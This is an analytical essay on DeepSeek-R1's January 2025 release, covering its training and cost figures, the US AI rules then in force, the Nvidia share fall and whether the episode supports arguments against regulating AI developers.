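# DeepSeek-R1's January 2025 release as an argument against US AI regulation

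## What DeepSeek released, and which US rules existed at the time

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, released a language model called R1. It came close to o1, a model from the American company OpenAI that had led the field since the previous September, in tests of mathematics, science and programming. R1 was free to download and cheap to use. A week later the share price of Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most leading AI developers use, fell 17% in a day. White House officials, investors and analysts cited the release as evidence that a Chinese company had nearly caught up and that legal duties on American developers were eroding the US lead. They argued that the country should drop or avoid such duties. Others cited the release as a reason to tighten the limits on selling advanced chips to China.

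To judge the argument against regulation, readers need to know what DeepSeek had made and what US law then required of its American competitors. Accounts from the time are often muddled on both points.

### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as a spin-off of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using large AI systems. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) traces the company's skill to the fund, whose staff already knew how to run large amounts of computing hardware efficiently. Specialists had respected DeepSeek's papers and models for at least a year before the public heard of the company.

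In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. This greatly reduces computation because each token uses only about 37 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and rated it comparable to two leading American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek put the cost of the chip time at $5.576 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and was soon disputed.

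Before V3, Google had used a mixture of experts for machine translation in 2020, the French company Mistral had used one in January 2024, and DeepSeek had described its own variant that same month. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes from this that V3 was not a surprise, at least in its architecture, though it notes that this is easier to see in hindsight.

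Much AI law depends on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on the kind of number that computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main US rules at the time started at 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times as much.

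V3 answers a question almost immediately, whereas a reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without documenting its method, and many observers assumed that foreign competitors were years behind. Ball, writing eight days after R1 came out, called that assumption a mistake. The method had turned out to be fairly simple, and a capable team could find it independently.

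DeepSeek made R1 by applying this kind of training to V3-Base, which is V3 after the 14.8 trillion tokens but before any training in conversation. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, the company gave the base model problems with checkable answers and had it write sixteen attempts at each. A program scored each attempt for a correct answer and the required layout. Over 10,400 rounds, training favoured attempts that beat their group's average and discouraged the rest, with no human-written solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The answers also grew longer, and the model rechecked its own steps more often. But R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable examples, then ran the reinforcement learning again with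 a reward for keeping to one language. It then added training on writing and other ordinary tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

DeepSeek's release notice (2025) advertised performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". Ball largely agreed, writing that R1 matched or nearly matched o1 on graduate-level science questions, the AIME and competitive programming. R1 was weaker elsewhere. According to DeepSeek's own paper, it could not use tools such as search engines and improved little on V3 in software engineering. DeepSeek's paid service charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, which Ball put at one twenty-seventh of o1's price.

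R1 also had open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published the model's numerical parameters so that anyone could download, run and alter it, under a licence that allowed commercial use. DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, and some of these could run on a good laptop. It did not release the training data. Among the leading American developers, only Meta released its best models with open weights. Open weights matter to lawmakers because a developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded, so a duty that applies only after release cannot prevent anyone from obtaining the model. DeepSeek acknowledges in the revised text of its paper that users can weaken R1's built-in protections by training it further, and rates the model's safety without outside filters as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

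V3 and R1 are easy to confuse. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, but it had also trained the finished V3, published in December, on outputs from an early R1-series model, which gave V3 some of its reasoning ability. The distinction that matters for the later debate is that the $5.6 million figure is for V3 and the o1-level scores are for R1.

### What a law can require before release

A pre-deployment requirement is a legal duty that a developer must meet before releasing a model. Under a testing duty, the developer must examine the model for particular dangers, such as whether it would help a novice build a biological weapon. Under a reporting duty, the developer may have to give a public body those test results, or may only have to disclose that a very large training run is under way, and it can continue without waiting for a reply. Registration puts the developer or the model on an official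 list.

Under pre-approval, the strictest form, a developer may not release a model until a regulator consents, so the regulator controls the release date and can refuse altogether. The US regulates medicines this way. People call all of these arrangements "regulation", but an objection to waiting months for a permit hardly applies to a requirement to submit a form.

### US law in January 2025

The main federal instrument was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Published in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president place demands on industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models, provisionally those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.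 A company had to report its training plans, its protections against intruders, who held the model weights, and how the model had performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until a federal standards agency issued guidance on red-teaming, the company had to report only the results of relevant tests it had already done. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

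This was a reporting duty, and the section that created it contains no step at which an official approves or blocks a model. On open weights, the order only asked the Commerce Department to gather views on their risks and benefits. In September 2024 the department tried to give the reporting duty a firmer basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft rule, also limited to reporting, that would have required leading developers and cloud companies to submit detailed information.

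President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day R1 came out. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among several dozen revoked Biden-era measures, most of them on subjects such as immigration, climate and public health. The preamble criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules. The document mentions AI only in the order's title and does not argue that reporting had slowed anyone down.

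California had come closest to a stronger law. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers would have had to test whether their models could cause critical harm, such as by attacking infrastructure or helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for an imminent threat to public safety.

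Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models the bill covered. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but accepted that California should act before a catastrophe. Four months later, R1 gave some support to his point about size, since its base model had used far less compute than the bill's threshold.

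AI legislation in other states mostly addressed discrimination by automated systems. Colorado passed a law against it, SB 205, in May 2024, which the legal blog Inside Global Tech contrasts with SB 1047's focus on public safety. The Colorado law was not due to take effect until 2026, and Governor Jared Polis complained about its complexity when he signed it. Ball counted similar bills in at least a dozen states. The Texas version, introduced in December 2024, would have created a central AI regulator with power to write binding rules. Analysts expected as many as a thousand AI bills in state legislatures during 2025, and several hundred already existed by late January. Ball, a critic of these bills, feared a patchwork of conflicting duties, but his account also shows that many were harmless and nearly all were still proposals.

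Congress had passed no general law on AI models. One bill that never became law, the ENFORCE Act, would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier models with open weights, a power well beyond the reporting requirements in Biden's order. Ball reports that it was nearly included in the annual defence bill in 2024.

In January 2025, no US law required developers to get a regulator's consent before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Nobody seems to have explicitly claimed otherwise, and people who wanted stricter law complained about this gap. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, lamented that AI companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). This was a little too strong, because the federal reporting duty was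 still in force, but it was right about model releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the federal government still required no such consent in the summer of 2026, when a new executive order on advanced AI again stopped short of licensing or preclearance.

### Timeline, September 2024 to January 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes its reporting rule for leading AI developers |
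| September 2024 | OpenAI shows o1-preview |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| Late 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview, R1-lite-preview, on the web |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI |
| 26 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app reaches first place in Apple's App Store |
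| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |
| 31 January 2025 | The Federal Register publishes Executive Order 14179 |

The preview in late 2024, which is often overlooked, gave people who followed the field closely some warning of R1. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the preview model with o1-preview and found similar results on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. DeepSeek had also said it would release R1 openly.

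DeepSeek's own notice dates R1's release to 20 January 2025, though some writers place it on 27 January, the day the market fell. Biden's Executive Order 14110 was also revoked on 20 January, as a presidential letter to Congress, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms. Others credit the order of 23 January with ending it. That mistake is understandable, because the later order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by saying that it revokes certain AI policies. But further down it refers to 14110 as already revoked, and directs officials to review what agencies had done under it and undo whatever stood in the way of American "dominance".

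Biden's order was revoked on the day R1 was released, so the federal reporting duty ended a week before the market fall made R1 a political event. The order had been in force for just under fifteen months, and one can still ask whether it held American companies back during that time. But from 21 January onward, anyone who cited R1 as a reason to lift rules on AI developers could only be arguing against the agency measures left over from the order, state laws and bills, or whatever Congress might pass.

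## The "Sputnik moment" comparison and the stock market fall

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) shows that American Google searches for "DeepSeek" climbed from the day of R1's release and peaked about a week later, on 28 January. By then a prominent investor had compared the model to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, and shares in the companies that supply AI developers had fallen steeply. Both events made the subsequent argument over regulation more urgent, but neither is evidence about what regulation does.

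### Andreessen, Trump and Schumer

On Sunday 26 January, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), posted on X that R1 was AI's "Sputnik moment". In a separate post, he also praised the model as a breakthrough and, because it was open, "a profound gift to the world". Reuters reported both posts in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025).

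The next day, President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). He also described cheaper AI as "good because you don't have to spend as much money".

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, took up the comparison on the same Monday. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) told the Senate that if Congress did not lead the way, "we are going to fall behind". He spoke of "today's announcement from China", though R1 had been out for a week. In a longer speech, apparently the following day, he recalled the space race and said that China was catching up (*Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). He called the news a wake-up call "that Congress desperately needs", whereas Trump had addressed his wake-up call to industry.

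### How well the comparison fits 1957

Anyone who calls R1 a Sputnik moment is claiming that it surprised the United States, that a rival had caught up or pulled ahead, and that the country had to respond. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, a 184-pound satellite that did little except send radio beeps.

The comparison holds up fairly well on surprise, though people who use it rarely mention that both events surprised the public more than specialists. Sputnik astonished the American public, but specialists knew a satellite was coming because the American and Soviet governments had both announced in 1955 that they intended to launch one. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 and published V3 before the end of 2024, and people who followed the field had noticed. Most Americans had not, and Zakaria wrote in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that they had assumed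 their funding, chips and inventiveness would keep them well ahead.

The comparison is weaker on parity. The Soviet Union reached orbit first, and the United States had no satellite until Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, almost four months later. R1 roughly matched a kind of model that OpenAI had shown a little over four months earlier, which puts DeepSeek nearer to the American position in January 1958 than to the Soviet one in October 1957. Sputnik also had a more direct military meaning than R1, because it went up on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile and so showed that Soviet warheads could reach American cities. And the Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret, whereas any American company could download R1 and build on it.

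Zakaria nevertheless thought R1 was in some ways the bigger event, because few people in 1957 had believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was ahead of America's in technology, and because DeepSeek was a private company. The writer Kenan Malik (2025) rejected the comparison altogether, arguing in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that it revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. A year after the release, Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, described a Sputnik moment "that sputtered", though he thought it had taught the industry something.

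The United States answered Sputnik with public money and new institutions. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, to pay for long-range military research. Congress created NASA in July, and in September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969, also grew out of the contest with the Soviet Union.

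None of these measures worked by lifting rules from private companies. Using Sputnik to argue for deregulation therefore requires the further premise that rules had slowed the Americans down, which the history of 1957 does not support.

A fair reply is that governments built the rockets of the 1950s, whereas private companies build and mostly fund today's AI models. The $500 billion Stargate plan for American data centres, announced by Trump days before the market fall, was to run on private money. The modern counterpart of a crash programme may therefore be to let companies move faster. But this assumes that the law was holding them back, which has to be shown from what the law required and what the companies did.

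### Different lessons from the same comparison

Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, came close to making that reply. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) describes the federal response to Sputnik as "an expensive crash program" and credits it with turning a laggard into the winner of the space race. For AI, however, he recommends open-source development and "low regulatory burdens" because software differs from rockets. Replacing a rocket that explodes takes a year, while a program can be copied to billions of people at once, and small teams around the world can write it. This is a decent argument for sharing code but less clearly one about regulation, for which Rampell relies on a separate claim that Biden's executive order had reduced America's lead. His firm invests in AI companies and so had a stake in the outcome.

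Schumer drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He wanted both parties to "pass the legislation and make the investments necessary" for the United States to win, which is closer to what Congress did in 1958. He did not say in the speech what the legislation should contain, and he too named American innovation as his guiding aim, so his speech was not a case for strict rules on developers either.

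Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of US competition law, until January 2025. In a New York Times essay that February, she argued that the largest American technology companies had grown complacent because they faced too few challengers at home. She thought the government had done too little to restrain these companies and should enforce antitrust law against them instead of protecting them as national champions.

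Other observers expected more spending. Meyer quotes Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, who predicted that the release would push Washington towards "increased federal investment in AI research and infrastructure". Itamar Friedman, who runs an Israeli software company, thought the money should go to smaller companies and universities, since good research no longer seemed to need the largest clusters of chips.

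The people who made the comparison mostly recommended what they already wanted. Schumer, for example, said DeepSeek was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. The comparison made their proposals sound more urgent but gave no reason to prefer one proposal to another.

### The fall of 27 January 2025

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by $24.20, or just under 17%, to close at $118.42. The company's market value shrank by $593 billion, according to Carew and colleagues. At the time this was the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on Wall Street, and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

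Other news organisations gave slightly different totals. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore gave $589 billion, and *Nvidia faces a reckoning as Chinese upstart raises questions* (Choe and Parvini, 2025), an Associated Press report, gave $595 billion. The outlets agree on the fall in the share price, so they probably used different counts of Nvidia's shares. The Reuters figure implies about 24.5 billion shares.

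Nukta (2025) reported that chipmakers, power companies and data-centre builders that investors associated with AI together lost more than $1 trillion. The losses hardly spread beyond that group. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7%, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025).

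The pattern among individual companies is more informative than the total. The figures below come from Carew and colleagues, except those for Amazon and Meta, which come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* by Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank.

| Company | Role in AI | Change in share price, 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Equipment for data centres | −29.9% |
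| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Data centres, partner in Stargate | −13.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Develops models, buys and designs chips | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Runs data centres, investor in OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Runs data centres, investor in Anthropic | +0.2% |
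| Meta | Develops models, buys chips | +1.9% |

Shares in companies that sell chips, electricity and equipment to AI developers fell the most. Among the big technology companies that buy those things, two gained and the rest lost far less.

### Why investors sold

Until then, most investors had assumed that better AI required ever more computing power, and Nvidia's share price had risen about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024 on that assumption. R1 seemed to undermine it. DeepSeek had reported spending under $6 million on chip time to train V3, far less than the usual estimates for American models, and many readers mistook this for the whole cost of R1. If a company could train a leading model so cheaply, developers would need fewer chips for each model and might cut their orders. Nvidia would then sell less than analysts had forecast, and its lower future profits would make its shares worth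 less.

The same reasoning applied further down the supply chain. Fewer chips would mean fewer data centres, which would need less equipment and electricity. According to Data Center Knowledge, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that DeepSeek called forecasts of American electricity demand into question, because AI accounted for about 75% of the demand in most projections up to 2035. This explains why an American power company lost more than a quarter of its value over DeepSeek's model.

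Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, described a related worry to Meyer. Investors had begun to think that "you can be a fast follower and capture a lot of the gains". A company that spends ten times as much to be first gets a poor return if others can copy the result cheaply a few months later. Trager added that nobody really knew whether this was true.

A small change in expectations can cause a 17% fall in the price of an expensive share. Nvidia was trading at 56 times its earnings, according to Carew and colleagues, so most of its price rested on profits many years away. In the simplest valuation formula, which assumes that a company pays out its profits and that they grow at a steady rate forever, the ratio of price to earnings equals 1/(r − g), where r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the yearly growth in profits. A ratio of 56 implies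 a gap between r and g of about 1.8 percentage points, and a price 17% lower implies a gap of about 2.15 points. Real valuations are more complicated, but under this formula investors could have wiped $593 billion off Nvidia's value by lowering their forecast of long-run annual growth by less than half a percentage point, without expecting chip sales to shrink.

The week's delay between R1's release and the market fall is still odd, especially as the V3 cost figure had been public since December. Taboga argues that prices moved once outside analyses and evidence of the app's popularity had circulated. The app had reached first place in the App Store only the day before the fall.

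### The Jevons effect

Several people thought investors had made a mistake. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called Nvidia's fall baffling in an essay that week. He thought that when training becomes cheaper, developers tend to put the savings into training a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much to them, and that their spending on chips then goes up.

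Fortune (2025) reported in February that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said investors misunderstood R1. He argued that developers would still need a great deal of computing power, especially for post-training, the stage at which they refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Huang had an interest in saying this, but R1 partly supported his argument, because reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer and so use more computing power per question than ordinary models.

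Some of the reassurance was weaker. Daniel Morgan, a manager at an investment company that held almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers and so hardly affected the market for data-centre chips. But the full R1 needed data-centre hardware, and only the small distilled versions could run on a laptop.

The more general objection goes back to 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became so cheap that people found many new uses for it. Economists call this the Jevons effect, or the Jevons paradox. Rampell applied it to AI four days after the market fall. Analysts at the bank Mizuho had already noted that lower costs could expand the market for AI, as Fortune (2025) reported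 on 28 January.

The Jevons effect occurs only if use grows by a larger factor than the computing needed per task falls, which economists describe as a price elasticity of demand greater than one. If a task comes to need only a tenth of the computing it did before, total demand for computing halves if people use the service five times as much, and doubles if they use it twenty times as much. Demand does not always respond this strongly to lower prices. People buy little extra salt, for example, when it gets cheaper. So the investors' conclusion in January 2025 did not necessarily follow, but the Jevons effect alone was not enough to prove it wrong.

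Judging by later figures, demand very probably did not fall. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. He also estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, grew roughly a hundredfold, from 0.53 trillion tokens at the time of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The number of tokens handled by the closed models of four leading American developers grew almost fortyfold, although their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

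Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. That is plausible, but the figures don't isolate the effect of lower prices. As he notes, developers also moved towards reasoning models and agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and use far more tokens for each one. Demand for chips might have grown almost as fast for that reason alone. The figures do show that cheap models like R1 did not lead to an overall drop in chip orders.

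### The recovery

Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% on Tuesday 28 January. On 18 February they traded above $143, slightly higher than before the fall, and The Japan Times (2025) declared the panic over. By then, the large technology companies had made clear that they would not cut their spending.

The shares fell again, to just above $94 in April. Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* attributes that slide to American trade restrictions, Chinese competition and a general retreat from technology shares, so DeepSeek could explain only part of it. On 25 June 2025 Nvidia closed at $154.31, beating its 6 January record. Two days later, Vlastelica's *Nvidia breakout puts $4 trillion market value within reach* (2025) reported that analysts expected Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet to raise their combined capital spending from $310 billion to about $350 billion in their next financial years. By October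 2026 Nvidia was worth close to $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), up from about $3.5 trillion just before the January 2025 fall.

February is the better end date for the DeepSeek episode. People sometimes give June, when the shares set a new record, but the April low had several other causes.

### What the fall measured

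Economists analyze episodes like this with event studies. They use a statistical model to estimate how a share's price would have moved without the event, subtract that from the actual change, and add up the differences over several days. The total is called a cumulative abnormal return.

Zhao, a researcher at Singapore Management University, applied the method to American companies from 21 January, the first trading day after R1's release, to 28 January. Zhao mainly wanted to find out what open AI models are worth to the companies that use them, so he or she counted how often each company had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. Shares in companies that had mentioned it did about 1.2% better than shares in those that had not, a gain of roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. AI developers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao analysed separately, had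 an abnormal return of −4.6%.

The gain was larger among companies that were short of money or had sensitive data to protect. This makes sense if investors thought such companies would benefit most from cheap models they could run on their own computers. Zhao found no comparable effect in the days before the release, or when sorting companies by how often they had mentioned tariffs. So investors expected money to move from the companies that supply AI to the companies that use it, and did not treat R1 as bad news for American business in general.

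Taboga took a simpler approach and compared R1 with Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026. Both came close to the best American models of their time. But K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of a leading OpenAI model, whereas R1 had sold for a small fraction of o1's price. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but the losses were concentrated in different companies. Nvidia dropped only 4.6% after K3, while two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%.

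K3 did not cause a fall similar to Nvidia's 17% drop, which suggests that the drop did not reflect alarm at China catching up. Unlike R1, K3 gave investors no reason to think that developers would need fewer chips. Taboga warns that these are raw price changes and that other news affected both periods, including company earnings in both and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran in July 2026. Still, the comparison fits investors' own explanation in January 2025 that they had lowered their forecasts of demand for chips.

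Those forecasts have no bearing on whether regulation had slowed American developers, because the investors' reasoning didn't depend on the law, or even on DeepSeek being Chinese. If a Texas company had published the same model with the same cost figure, Nvidia's shareholders would have had the same reason to sell. Rules on AI models are also not written for the companies that lost most. Biden's order had applied to AI developers and owners of computing clusters, while Nvidia sells chips and Vistra sells electricity. Meta, which does develop large models, gained on the day. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded.

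A better test would be how share prices moved when the rules changed, but prices from that week cannot isolate the effect of Trump revoking Biden's order. He revoked it on the day of R1's release, a public holiday when American markets were closed. The Stargate announcement followed almost at once and sent AI shares sharply upwards, so any effect of the revocation would be mixed up with the effects of R1's release and Stargate.

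## What DeepSeek spent, and what the six-million-dollar figure counts

The cost figure of a little under $6 million that alarmed Nvidia's shareholders came from a table in DeepSeek's paper on V3, published a month earlier. Within days, critics responded with figures above a billion dollars.

Both sets of numbers can be right, because they measure different costs. Final-run cost is the price of the chip time for the training run that produced a model. It excludes research, failed runs, staff and hardware purchases. Total development cost is everything a company spends to be able to make a model, including chips, experiments and salaries.

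Much of the press coverage misapplied the six-million-dollar figure. On the day of the market fall, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said it had made R1 for under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. That cost was V3's, and DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until September 2025. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* compared the same figure with American models "that cost billions", which is closer to what a leading American developer spends in a year than to the cost of a training run.

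### The final runs

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 chip hours, or 3.7 days on the company's 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip hours. Two smaller stages then trained the model to handle longer documents and to answer users.

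The figures for R1's added training appear in a supplement to the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that the journal Nature published in September 2025. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to make R1 itself. It used another 5,000 chip hours to produce example answers for R1 to learn from.

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
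| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training to answer users | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid this rent. Analysts who make similar estimates use rates from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put V3's training cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

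Just below its total, DeepSeek stated that the figure was "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to measure what that part contributes.) Some people accused the company of deceiving the public with the figure. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, told Fox Business that DeepSeek had put it out "specifically to harm U.S. companies". But DeepSeek had published it in a technical paper a month before the market fell, with the main omissions listed beside it. DeepSeek also disclosed in the R1 supplement that it first tried its methods on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, a cost that the supplement's table leaves out.

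The $294,000 figure for R1 caused a second round of confusion. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from Nature's news pages, said DeepSeek had made its model for $300,000, though the article explains that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Nobody could have made R1 for $294,000 without already having V3-Base. Adding R1's figure to the cost of V3's first two stages gives about $5.9 million, so the journalists who wrote in January that R1 had cost under $6 million were, more or less by accident, right about the final runs.

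### Checking DeepSeek's arithmetic

Several well-known people in the industry suspected that the V3 figure was false. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, thought their suspicion was implausible and checked the figure against what the chips can do.

By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision DeepSeek used. Over 2.664 million hours of chip time, or 9.6 billion seconds, the chips could therefore have performed up to 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. Training used about 23% of that theoretical capacity, a share engineers call utilisation. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

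If the reported cost were implausibly low, it would imply an impossibly high utilisation of the chips. Epoch AI considered 23% unimpressive, and wrote that DeepSeek's numbers were "if anything high" for a model of this design. Utilisation was probably no higher because the model is a mixture of experts, with specialised parts of the network on different chips, so nearly every token has to travel between chips many times. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to the right experts could have taken more than eleven days of the 55-day run if DeepSeek had used only its slower network, and this was just one of several such transfers. DeepSeek avoided much of the delay by having chips calculate while data was moving, and by steering each token towards experts that were close together.

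Some doubters pointed out that V3 performed better than other models trained with similar amounts of computing. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, used about twice as much and scored markedly lower on standard tests. Epoch AI attributed this to design improvements that Llama lacked, and perhaps to better data.

Epoch AI showed that the stated chip hours would have been enough for the stated training, but not that DeepSeek used no more. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published the weights, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it trained on. Still, the figure would have to be badly wrong to change the argument. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, with the same efficiency, the main training would have cost about $10.7 million, less than the tens of millions usually estimated for American competitors.

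Epoch AI also estimated the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, months before DeepSeek disclosed it. The group assumed 8,000 rounds of training, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts at every question, and about 4,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 2.1 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²³ operations, or roughly $1 million at V3's utilisation. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything added to V3, including the later stages, and thought it equally likely to be too high or too low.

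The published $294,000 is less than a third of the $1 million Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI was right that R1 had cost little compared with V3, but it overestimated the number of attempts and underestimated the chip time each one took, and these errors partly cancelled out. DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That is about a hundredth as many attempts as Epoch AI had assumed. Yet the R1-Zero stage cost a fifth of $1 million, so each attempt must have taken about twenty times as much chip time as expected. Longer answers explain some of this, and the chips probably also ran at a much lower utilisation, since a model has to write an answer one token at a time.

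The later disclosure also bears on an accusation from January. Analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis suggested in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that DeepSeek had left R1's computing out of its paper because the number would reveal how many chips it had. They expected the example answers, especially, to have needed a lot of computing. DeepSeek says it used a quarter as many chips for R1 as for V3 and spent only $10,000 on the examples. The final set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. At the price DeepSeek charged the public for R1's output, that much text would cost about $9,400. Discarded attempts would add to this, but $10,000 is believable. All of these figures still come from DeepSeek alone, since Nature's referees could not have audited its chip logs.

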